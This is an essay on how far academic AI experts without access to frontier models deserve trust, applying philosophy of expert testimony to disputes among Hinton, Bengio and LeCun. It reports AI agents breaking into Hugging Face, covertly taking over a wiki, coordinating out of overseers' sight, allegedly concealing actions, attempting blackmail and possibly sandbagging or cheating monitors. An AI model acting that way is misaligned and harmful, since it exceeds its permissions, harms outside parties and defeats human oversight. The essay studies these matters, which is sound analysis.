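# How credible are academic AI experts who lack access to frontier models?

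## The experts in question and the access they lack

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists whose research on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, underlies today's artificial intelligence. Journalists often call them the "godfathers" of AI. Legislators and reporters ask all three where the technology is heading, and their answers conflict. None of them works at a company that builds the most capable systems, so none has the daily access to those systems that the companies' staff have. How much weight their opinions deserve is therefore a separate question from which of them is right.

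The disagreement intensified in autumn 2026. In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had disclosed that its AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Hinton briefed US senators privately on 16 September and then told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" and asked governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines and aircraft.

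LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the interview he used the phrase about the rogue-agent incidents, which he blames on leaky containment. In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean).

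Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, found no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is and no widely accepted estimate of when one might come. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and Veiga cites, current systems show early signs of some of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. That report came out before the July break-in. Because the evidence is this unsettled, senators and newspaper readers have to rely on testimony.

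### Three kinds of outsider

The three men shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They have since followed different career paths.

Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield (Fortune, 2026). He worked at Google until 2023 and left after becoming deeply concerned about AI's risks. Common Dreams, a news site, goes further and says he quit so that he could warn people.

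Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the most cited living scientist in any field, according to the count used in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build advanced AI that is trustworthy by design. The governments of Canada and Germany gave LawZero CAN$300 million in September 2026, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

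LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025 and has long been a professor at New York University. He now runs his own company, AMI Labs. It builds "world models" for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*), which are systems meant to learn how their surroundings behave and predict what will happen next.

"Outsider" means something different for each of the three. Hinton worked inside a leading company, but his view of it is three years old, a long time in this field. Bengio, a university scientist with a non-profit institute, comes closest to being a pure outsider. LeCun has the most recent inside experience, but he also has a business that stands to gain if customers come to think the leading companies' approach is limited.

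In this report, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether it is available to the public or still internal to the company. Veiga reports that OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in to a combination of models, one of which was an "even more capable" system still in internal testing. A professor with a paid ChatGPT account could not have bought access to that system. An outside academic is a researcher at a university or non-profit institute with no privileged access to a frontier company's models or records. An insider is a current employee of a company that builds frontier models. Bengio and Hinton are outside academics. LeCun, who has a university post and a start-up, fits the definition only in part, though he has no more right than they do to see the leading companies' records.

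### What each level of access shows

Researchers can have different levels of access to AI models. The most basic is the chat window that any customer uses. The next is API access, which lets researchers use a company's model over the internet through their own programs, without seeing its internal workings. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run, alter and inspect the trained parameters (the numbers set by training). Pre-release access is permission to test a model before the public can use it. The deepest levels include access to a company's own files.

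| Level | What a researcher can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Single replies, as a customer sees them | The instructions and filters that the company has wrapped around the model |
| API access | How often a behaviour occurs over thousands of trials, with chosen settings and tools | The model's internal workings, and any unreleased model |
| Open weights | Every internal state, and the effect of changing it | Usually the training data and the training history |
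| Pre-release testing | Abilities and faults before the public meets them | Whatever the company chooses not to share |
| Training checkpoints (copies saved at stages of training) | When a behaviour first appeared, and after which kind of training | What the model did later, in real use |
| Internal logs and incident records | What agents did inside the company, and how staff responded | Whatever the company failed to record |

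These levels of access differ in both timing and depth. Pre-release access concerns timing, and a company can let testers in early but show them only the model's replies to their prompts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three depths. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and may allow fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. White-box access covers everything inside the model, so the evaluator can observe and change its internal states. Open weights give anyone white-box access, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their strongest models.

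Suppose a professor asks a released model to write code for a cyberattack, and the model produces something useless. The model may lack the skill, it may have the skill but refuse because the company trained it to, or it may be underperforming for some other reason, including a deliberate one. These explanations have very different implications for safety, but they can look the same from outside. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that the safeguards on a released product can hide a model's full capabilities, and that query limits can leave an evaluator with too few trials for a statistically sound result. Seeing the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, helps to distinguish a refusal from a real inability.

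*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a further category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers material around the model: training data, source code, logs, internal documents, and "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse requests. As of January 2026, outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data, chains of thought or even basic documentation. Developers acknowledge that such information matters to their own confidence in their safeguards, yet they expect outsiders to reach a verdict without it.

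Even so, outsiders can discover some of what AI agents do without access to the models. In another of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for two months, and no monitoring system caught it. Two outside researchers found it by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). Outsiders can find the traces agents leave when they act in the world, but the company holds the record of what the agents were "thinking" at the time. Outsiders have occasionally seen such records too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three investigators, who did not include Hinton or Bengio, examined how OpenAI's agents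 had coordinated the Hugging Face break-in on a message board that nobody had sanctioned.

### Competence and honesty

A listener who cannot check a claim has to rely on the speaker's competence to know whether it is true and honesty in reporting what they believe. Access affects competence, and independence affects honesty. In the AI debate, experts tend to have one without the other, because the people who can read the logs receive salaries and often shares from the companies, while those without such ties have no access to the logs.

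The case for the outside scientists starts with that independence. Bengio's best argument for it is his own past. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at those companies, Bengio (2026) admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, which he calls motivated reasoning. If a tenured professor could fall into it, an employee whose wealth depends on the next model surely can. The scientists also have decades of practice in judging evidence about neural networks. Access alone does not supply that practice, and logs are of little use to someone who cannot tell a fluke from a pattern.

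Their prestige is a weaker credential than it looks. Hinton's Nobel Prize for work on the foundations of the field shows that he understood neural networks very well, but he may still not know what an unreleased model did last month.

This is the critics' main argument, and the scientists' own words partly support it. Bengio grants in the same letter that company staff have "vastly more information and resources than the public". In the interview that Ma describes, Hinton cited the Hugging Face break-in and cases of an AI attempting to blackmail a researcher, all of which were already in the news. At the Security Council, Bengio responded to the suspicion that the alarm was a marketing stunt by saying that many independent experts had validated the behaviour. On these points both men are relaying other people's findings, so their testimony can be no more reliable than the disclosures and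 investigations behind it.

How much this lack of access weakens an expert's credibility depends on the claim. Hinton also argues that an AI far more intelligent than people would often take control simply because that is the way to get things done. This is reasoning about goals and means, and company logs would not settle it. But he also says that the agents in July conspired to hide their actions from researchers, which is a factual claim that has to be checked against the logs. LeCun's confident statement that the agents did what people had asked of them is also a factual claim, and he has no privileged access to the records either. Reassuring claims need evidence as much as alarming ones do, though critics of outside experts tend to demand it only from the side they dislike.

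Nobody in the dispute is strictly disinterested. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with the risks of AI. His own company gives him an agenda too. Bengio points out that LawZero answers to no shareholders, but governments fund it to avert the danger he describes, and in his letter he mentions a plan to secure billions more and invites readers to join. None of this shows that either man is insincere, but experts who are independent of the frontier companies can still have interests of their own.

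Insiders can also fail on both counts. Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley and a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the young company employees who talk of catastrophe do no engineering, and that those who resign know it will attract attention. This is Jordan's impression, and he gives no count. Still, he has a point that working at an AI company proves less than people assume, because an employee may never see the evidence.

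### Whether only builders are heard

Some people who regard frontier AI as dangerous nevertheless help to build it, and one of their defences is that governments and rival companies listen only to those with a leading model of their own. If cautious people refuse to build, they argue, only the incautious will be heard. This defence depends on outsiders having little influence. If a professor without access can persuade a legislature, much of the reason for joining the race disappears, leaving the claim that safety research itself needs the strongest models.

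Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay at a frontier company, especially the information available there. He rejects the companies' stated reasons for racing, which are that China must not win and that each firm trusts only itself to deploy the technology morally. He asks people at these companies who put safety first to leave.

The briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders convened in September 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that only people who build AI get a hearing. The announced speakers were Hinton, Ajeya Cotra, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for greater caution. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The Next Web contrasts this with the Senate's 2023 AI forums, where technology executives were asked what rules they could accept. But Cotra was there because she was one of the two METR staff members who had investigated the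 Hugging Face break-in, so one of the three speakers had unusual access. Speaking privately to senators for an hour is also not the same as influencing them.

Outsiders, however, had long been warning about AI. Veiga traces the worry back to the mathematician Alan Turing in 1951, but reports that new warnings from within the industry revived the debate in September. Bengio relied on those warnings too, telling AFP, "There's a reason that companies are saying this is going too fast". He spoke at the Security Council alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and said their speeches were very similar to his own. When AI developers and outsiders give the same audience the same message, the audience's reaction doesn't show which of them it believed.

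Hinton and Bengio are also poor guides to what an ordinary academic could achieve. They became famous before the present companies led the field, and their fame gives them opportunities that most professors lack. A young researcher who took Bengio's advice and resigned would gain independence, but their inside knowledge would grow more outdated each month, and they would have no Turing Award to compensate. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic that September with a public warning, drew wide attention without any such prize, but he was newsworthy because he had worked inside the company.

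## How a non-specialist can judge an expert's testimony

A senator who has heard Hinton warn of catastrophe and LeCun dismiss the warning cannot settle the matter by reading up on neural networks. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, named this the "novice/2-expert problem", in which a listener who cannot judge the subject has to decide which of two disagreeing people with a claim to expertise deserves more trust. Goldman thought that novices could sometimes do this rationally without becoming experts.

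He compares the non-specialist to a juror hearing two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. In another of his examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Critics of Hinton and Bengio make a similar complaint, that the two lack access to the frontier models they describe.

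Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. In AI, a person can quickly lose one of these while keeping the other, as Hinton's three years away from Google show.

### Goldman's five tests

Goldman lists five sources of evidence for judging experts: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. A credential such as the Turing Award would not help an official choose between Hinton and LeCun, because both have won it.

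Most of what the two men could say to support their views is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning a novice cannot check whether it is true. The official can still notice if one of them answers every objection while the other answers none, which Goldman counts as indirect evidence of greater expertise. He adds that quick, smooth answers may only show practice in debate. The official could reduce the risk of mistaking that practice for expertise by having the two men exchange objections and replies in writing. Hinton would have to respond to LeCun's view that the July break-in was a failure of containment, and LeCun would have to respond to Hinton's charge that the agents hid what they were doing. The official would learn who had engaged with the evidence, but might not learn who had interpreted it correctly.

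Agreement from other experts looks more solid, and Goldman takes most trouble over the cases where it is worthless. A guru's thousand followers believe whatever the guru believes, so counting them adds nothing. He shows this with probabilities. Let H be the disputed claim and X and Y two experts who both assert it. Their joint testimony favours H by the factor

A non-specialist can estimate how strongly the testimony of two experts, X and Y, supports a claim by multiplying two ratios. The first is the probability that X would assert the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that X would assert it if it were false. The second is the probability that Y would agree with X if the claim were true, divided by the probability that Y would agree with X if it were false.

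The second bracket is Y's contribution. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Y contributes by running a separate experiment, or by checking X's reasons for a flaw X missed.

Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this calculation is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail when a follower has picked a leader with care, because the choice is then some evidence that the leader is reliable. Bengio's agreement with Hinton about the July agents is weaker evidence than a second investigation would be, because both men rely on published accounts of the same incident. It is still some evidence,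 because Bengio could spot a bad inference in those accounts.

Credentials give a non-specialist little reason to trust Hinton over LeCun or LeCun over Hinton, since they shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same body of work. Goldman treats a credential as a special case of agreement, in which established authorities confirm that someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. The award is excellent evidence that both men had mastered those of their field by 2018.

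An expert's interests are usually the easiest thing for a novice to check. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may prefer to pay for studies of drugs they already expect to succeed, but a reader who knew the sponsor would still be right to give favourable conclusions less weight. Hinton does slightly better than LeCun on this test, because LeCun runs a company with a rival approach to sell. Goldman also warns about bias across a whole field, which novices have little hope of detecting. Researchers competing for money may habitually overstate their results to outsiders, and that suspicion applies as much to people who study AI's dangers as to people who build AI.

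Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. His example is a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130, which few people can verify now but anyone there will be able to verify on the day. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right has shown real knowledge, especially when there were so many possible answers that luck is an unlikely explanation. Goldman adds that this trust can reasonably extend to people whom a proven expert trains or recommends.

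Forecasts of what language models would be able to do can already be scored in this way, but if a forecast of human extinction came true, no one would be left to use the score. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts suffer from much the same biases. If he is right, the official should give weight to a record of successful forecasts and very little to eminence without one.

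### Does using the tests already take expertise?

The tests leave the official with a slight preference at best. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) raises a more basic problem. He accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people do use them, but argues that using them well in a live dispute takes the expertise that novices lack.

He makes the argument test by test, mostly using climate change as his example. Experts hired by industry can match real scientists in debate and may well beat them. Climate sceptics dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink, and a novice can reject that charge only by knowing how much scientists in the field should rely on one another. All scientists rely on colleagues to some extent, as a biologist does in accepting evolutionary theory partly on trust, but the healthy amount varies by specialism and only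 a specialist can judge it. Credentials do not help either, because the sceptics included Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. When sceptics are accused of having a financial interest, they reply that climate scientists depend on grants.

Even a track record can be hard to interpret. Levy points out that a driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if a government acts on an AI warning and nothing terrible happens, the warning may have been sound or needless.

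Levy concludes that the criteria help people extend their trust to new sources but don't justify that trust. People who already trust good universities and journals use credentials and consensus to find other good sources, but those who start with bad ones end up with more bad sources, even if they apply the criteria just as conscientiously. He likens a novice who tries to do more than extend trust in this way to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgement in someone else's field. Vu Duc, Hiernaux and Sartenaer took this for radical scepticism about learning from experts. In his reply, *Knowledge about skepticism*, Levy says that novices can gain knowledge from experts and be justified in holding it. He doubts only that Goldman's criteria provide the justification.

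Levy concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out, because the judge can build on what the experts agree on. Hinton and LeCun, for example, both accept that the July break-in happened but disagree about whether the agents were doing what people asked. An official can therefore narrow their dispute about the future of humanity to that question, which company records might answer.

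Levy's examples are also a poor match for a dispute this recent. He reasons that if a simple check could settle a persistent controversy, people would already have used it. That is persuasive about climate science, where organised deception has prolonged the argument for decades, but much less so when the incident is a few months old and hardly anyone has seen the files.

A non-specialist can find out whether an expert has seen the relevant evidence far more easily than whether the expert reasons well. Anyone can ask Hinton or LeCun if he has read OpenAI's logs, and a legislature can summon the people who have. Levy similarly recommends that we stop coaching novices and build institutions that make reliable sources easier to recognise, as trade associations and stock exchanges did for strangers who wanted to do business.

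None of this helps the official judge whether machines much cleverer than people would try to take control, because company logs cannot settle that question. Both men are qualified to discuss it, but the official has no good way to choose between them, so Levy's objection still holds here.

### Disinterestedness

People who say that university scientists deserve a hearing because they have nothing to sell are appealing to an old norm of science, disinterestedness. The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, included it in the "ethos of science", a set of norms that bind scientists and draw their legitimacy from the values of scientific institutions. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, stresses that Merton meant a feature of institutions, a "distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives", rather than a personal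 virtue.

BITSS's *Merton's norms and the Scientific Ethos* reproduces a passage in which Merton lists cliques and "prolific but trivial publications" among the ways scientists promote themselves. He still thought false claims were rare, and he credited much of this to scientists' accountability to their peers. BITSS, a group that promotes research transparency, adds that the norm is hardest to keep when a job depends on publications or citations.

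If disinterestedness comes from peer control, as Merton argued, it does not extend to everything a professor says. A journal article by Bengio has to get past reviewers eager to find mistakes, but a remark he makes to reporters after a Senate briefing does not. Peer control also weakens when peers cannot repeat the work, as with any claim about a model that only its maker can run. Even a published paper about such a model depends partly on trust, whoever wrote it. A company scientist who releases enough for others to check a result has submitted to more peer control than a laureate giving an interview.

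In September 2026, a group of mathematicians cited their independence from AI companies to make their concerns about AI more credible. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) announced that 42 mathematicians in Britain's national academy of sciences had written to its president, Paul Nurse, about the speed of AI development. Green, an Oxford mathematician, wanted to answer people who dismissed the alarm as company hype, so the signatories declared near the top of their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, "None of us have any significant involvement with AI companies". Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, supported the letter and hosted Green's announcement on his blog, but he was ineligible to sign because of his collaborations with the industry.

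The rule did what Green wanted, since nobody could accuse the 42 signatories of protecting their shares. But it excluded at least one person who had worked closely with the companies, and it could not add to what the signatories knew. The blindfolded man in Goldman's example had no motive to lie about the cars, but he could not see them. Green says mathematicians can see "independently, and very clearly" that the speed is worrying. That is believable for mathematics, where they can read what the machines produce. Concluding that civilisation is in danger requires further premises, and a number theorist may know no more about those than a well-read civil servant.

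Experts with a stake in AI can disclose their interests, and readers can then weigh their testimony instead of excluding it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) told readers that he had contacts at OpenAI, early access to some of its models (typically by a few days) and free use of its paid ones, but had never taken money from the company. He also disclosed an interest on the other side. His group in Cambridge had hoped to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and the success of language models had removed one of the main reasons for that work. Readers can allow for these interests and still learn from what he has seen.

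### Which claims need access

An expert's general competence is different from their authority on a particular question. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) ties that authority to how well founded their belief about the question is. An official should therefore sort the claims before ranking the experts.

| Claim | Example from the AI dispute | Evidence it needs | What an outsider loses |
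|---|---|---|---|
| What the newest model can do | LeCun's view that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity | Thorough tests of that model, including versions without safeguards | A great deal, above all before release |
| Why a given incident happened | Whether the July agents conspired or did as people asked | Logs, chains of thought, staff records | Nearly everything, until someone with access publishes |
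| How a class of learning systems behaves | Hinton's argument that very intelligent systems would often seek control as a means to other goals | Theory, published research, experiments on open-weight models | Something, since results may not carry over to stronger models |
| What risk society should accept | Bengio's call to license frontier AI | Values, together with estimates of the risk | Hardly anything on the values |

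Lack of access to the newest model does more to weaken the testimony of a professor who says it can't do something than of one who points to something it has already done. One public success is enough to prove that a model can do something, and an outsider can verify it. To show that a model can't do something, a tester needs the strongest version and good elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that draw out what a model can do. A professor who says that an unreleased model can do something nobody has demonstrated is in no better a position than one who says it can't.

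Hinton and LeCun both depend on published accounts of incidents such as the July break-in, so an official who wants to know what happened should call the investigators instead.

Outsiders are more credible when they make general claims about learning systems, because the mathematics of training is public and anyone with enough computing power can experiment on open-weight models. Insiders still have the advantage of knowing whether such claims hold for the strongest models.

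Experts rarely say which parts of a claim are observation, forecast or value judgement. When Hinton says that Congress might have one year left to impose safety measures, he is combining a view of current models, a forecast of progress and a judgement about how much danger is tolerable. An official can separate these parts by asking which of them rest on something Hinton has seen.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

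A dispute among mathematicians shows that access matters little once people agree on the facts. On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. A week earlier, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026), AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

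The medallists concede in their first sentence that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. But they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that large numbers of true-or-false verdicts could ruin the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also object to rushed announcements that leave no time to credit earlier work.

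Gowers, also a medallist, did not sign. He had tried some of the models before release, but that was not his reason. He wrote that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others want to understand in order to solve problems. He belongs to the second group and did not want to tell them that their temperament was wrong.

*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) gives an insider's view and an outsider's. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and welcomed truths that people can use without fully grasping them. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists that understanding is the point. But he said universities had spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they produced, and it was strange to blame machines for being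 good at it. Neither man disputed what the models could do, and seeing a company's logs would not change their views or the medallists'.

More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. Goldman's warning about followers applies when we use the signatures to settle a question of fact, because a signatory who simply trusts Tao adds little evidence. But each signature also records what one more person wants mathematics to be for, so the total is a rough, self-selected poll of a profession. The medallists' prizes give them standing to speak about mathematics, but a prize in any subject gives its winner no special right to decide how much danger everyone else should live with. On questions of acceptable risk, then, outside scientists' expertise and their lack of access both matter little.

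The declaration expresses values, but it also predicts that mass-produced proofs would stifle new ideas, and the medallists could turn out to be wrong about that.

### Putting numbers on testimony

A non-specialist can also use the formula behind Goldman's treatment of agreement to compare witnesses. A likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing some testimony if a claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false. Your odds on the claim after hearing the testimony should be your earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. All the probabilities below are invented for illustration.

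Suppose an outside scientist warns of a danger with probability 0.6 if it is real and 0.3 if it is not. The outsider's warning is then 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 times as likely when the danger is real. An insider, who could lose money and friendships by speaking out, warns less often in both cases, with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not. The insider's warning is 0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8 times as likely when the danger is real. The insider is more likely to stay silent about a real danger, but a warning from the insider is stronger evidence, with a ratio four times as high, because the insider so seldom raises false alarms.

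An outsider who reassures has a ratio of (1 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.57. If two outsiders warn, one reassures and all three reached their views independently, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 0.57, about 2.3. If the two who warn share all their evidence, their warnings count once, and the result is 2 × 0.57, about 1.1. For an official who began by thinking the danger 10% likely, the results are:

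| Testimony | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One outsider warns | 2 | 18% |
| One insider warns against personal interest | 8 | 47% |
| Two outsiders warn, one reassures, all independent | 2.3 | 20% |
| The same three, but the two who warn share all their evidence | 1.1 | 11% |

A panel of three eminent scientists can thus leave the official almost exactly where the day began.

The ratio depends on both the witness and the claim. An outsider who has read only news reports about the July break-in might be about as likely to blame the agents whether or not they were at fault, which gives a ratio close to 1. The same person's testimony about how neural networks respond to a particular kind of training could have a much higher ratio.

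An insider's silence is also evidence, with a ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63. Five silent colleagues would therefore outweigh one warning if their silences were independent. They probably are not, since the same employer pays all of them and the same confidentiality agreements may bind them.

Levy would ask where the official is supposed to get these probabilities. The insider's false-alarm rate matters most. Michael Jordan suspects that people who resign know it will attract attention, which in these terms means he suspects the rate is higher than 0.05. If it were 0.2, the insider's warning would have a ratio of 2, the same as the outsider's.

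## Whether neural-network pioneers speak outside their field

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure for the chance of human extinction was based on neither science nor research, and was not scientific just because a scientist had given it. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes the remark and Hinton's reply. Huang sells chips to AI companies, so he has an obvious reason to want the figure ignored. Still, it is fair to ask how much a prize for work on neural networks adds to the credibility of a claim that also depends on virology, computer security and politics.

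In philosophers' terms, Huang was accusing Hinton of epistemic trespassing, or passing judgement in a field whose evidence or skills he lacks.

### Ballantyne's account

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Nathan Ballantyne (2018) treats a field as a set of questions, and an expert as someone with enough relevant evidence to answer them reliably or responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Experts can still be wrong. Newton was an expert in the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken.

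Ballantyne's best-known example of a trespasser is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace. Pauling later announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers found no such effects in their studies, he accused them of fraud and careless science. Makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign.

Pauling is an easy case because medicine clearly had its own experts on the subject. Ballantyne is more interested in "hybridized" questions, which require evidence or skills from two or more fields. For example, working out what killed the dinosaurs takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist who answers alone may lack the other fields' evidence, their skills, or both. Ballantyne thinks a geologist who realises this should become less confident, but can reasonably keep investigating. The geologist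 can also stay within geology by saying what the rocks imply if the climatologists are right about the temperature.

He considers three defences that a trespasser might offer:

- The other field has no evidence or skills that bear on the question. This works against astrology, but it usually takes some knowledge of a field to show that the field is worthless.
- The trespasser's own evidence settles the matter. If so, it is hard to explain why informed people are still arguing.
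- The trespasser's skills carry over. Ballantyne expects to hear this one most often, and he spends longest on it.

Skills sometimes carry over to new tasks. In an experiment at a Cincinnati school, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target, and those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. But the two tasks were almost the same, and psychologists find much less transfer between tasks that differ more. People also apply skills where they don't work. When researchers asked schoolchildren the age of the captain of a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, about three quarters gave a number. Experts who speak outside their field rarely have a track record there to show whether their skills apply, and even if those skills transfer perfectly, they still need to learn the new field's evidence.

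Ballantyne advises learning the other field, sticking to narrower questions, or getting what he calls an "easement" by having colleagues from the other field test the answer. Bengio has something like an easement when he presents the International AI Safety Report, which many specialists write together, but not for everything he posts on his blog.

### Ballantyne's critics

Ballantyne addresses experts who recognise that they have strayed outside their field, which Pauling apparently never did. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, wants an account that also covers people like Pauling. He locates the wrong in the relation between speaker and audience, because the trespasser abuses an expert's authority and neglects how vulnerable novices are to it. On this view, the gap in their knowledge matters a great deal. If Hinton speculates about engineered viruses on television,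 most viewers cannot correct him as a virologist could.

A disclaimer may not fix this. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that expert witnesses who speak outside their field are still trespassing even if they say they are not giving an expert opinion. Courts have stricter rules than television studios, but viewers find it about as hard as jurors do to ignore who is speaking.

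Other philosophers think that experts may cross boundaries more often than Ballantyne allows, because neighbouring fields overlap. An electrician who tells a plumber that a pipe runs too close to a cable has not trespassed on plumbing. A security engineer should likewise listen when a neural-network researcher says that an AI agent may try routes a human intruder would never bother with. This authority weakens as the subject gets further from the expert's own field. People who train neural networks learn a fair amount about how AI agents might defeat a security system, but almost nothing about how governments behave in a crisis.

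Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, agree that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers suppose. But they argue that a competent outsider also needs a sense of when to defer and to whom, which people develop through long experience in a field and trespassers almost always lack. They think outsiders can disagree with specialists, but should do so cautiously and take the specialists' opinions very seriously.

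### Three statements

In autumn 2026 each of the three pioneers made a claim to which we can apply Ballantyne's two conditions.

| Statement | Fields involved | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: a 10% chance of extinction within ten years is not unreasonable | Machine learning, computer security, virology, risk analysis, political science | The pace of progress, what very capable systems would try to do, and how well human defences would hold | Companies know most about progress, and governments and specialists about defences. Nobody has observed a system much cleverer than people |
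| Bengio: companies' fixes may select for AI that cheats without being caught | Machine learning, monitoring | How much cheating occurs before and after a fix, including cheating that the company's usual monitor misses | The companies, for their own models. Anyone with enough computing power can run smaller versions on open-weight models |
| LeCun: the 2026 incidents came from badly designed sandboxes | Computer security, machine learning, the management of risky engineering | The design of the sandboxes, the instructions to the agents, and logs of what the agents did | The organisations that ran the agents, and the few investigators they let in |

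### Hinton's 10%

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Responding to this estimate, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that 10% seemed not unreasonable, but that nobody really knew how to arrive at a sensible figure. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) has the fullest account of the interview. Hinton also said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less.

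In the same interview he said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it is unclear how he can rule out 1%. Perhaps he meant it would be silly to be sure the risk was that low, which is easier to defend.

Breaking the estimate into stages shows how much of it lies outside machine learning. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier stages have happened.

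| Stage | Whose subject it mostly is | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI far more capable than people arrives within ten years | Machine learning | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| It tries to take control | Machine learning, in part | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| People fail to stop it | Security, political science | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Everyone dies | Virology, public health, risk analysis | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
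| All four (multiplied) | | 1.4% | 10.5% | 25.2% |

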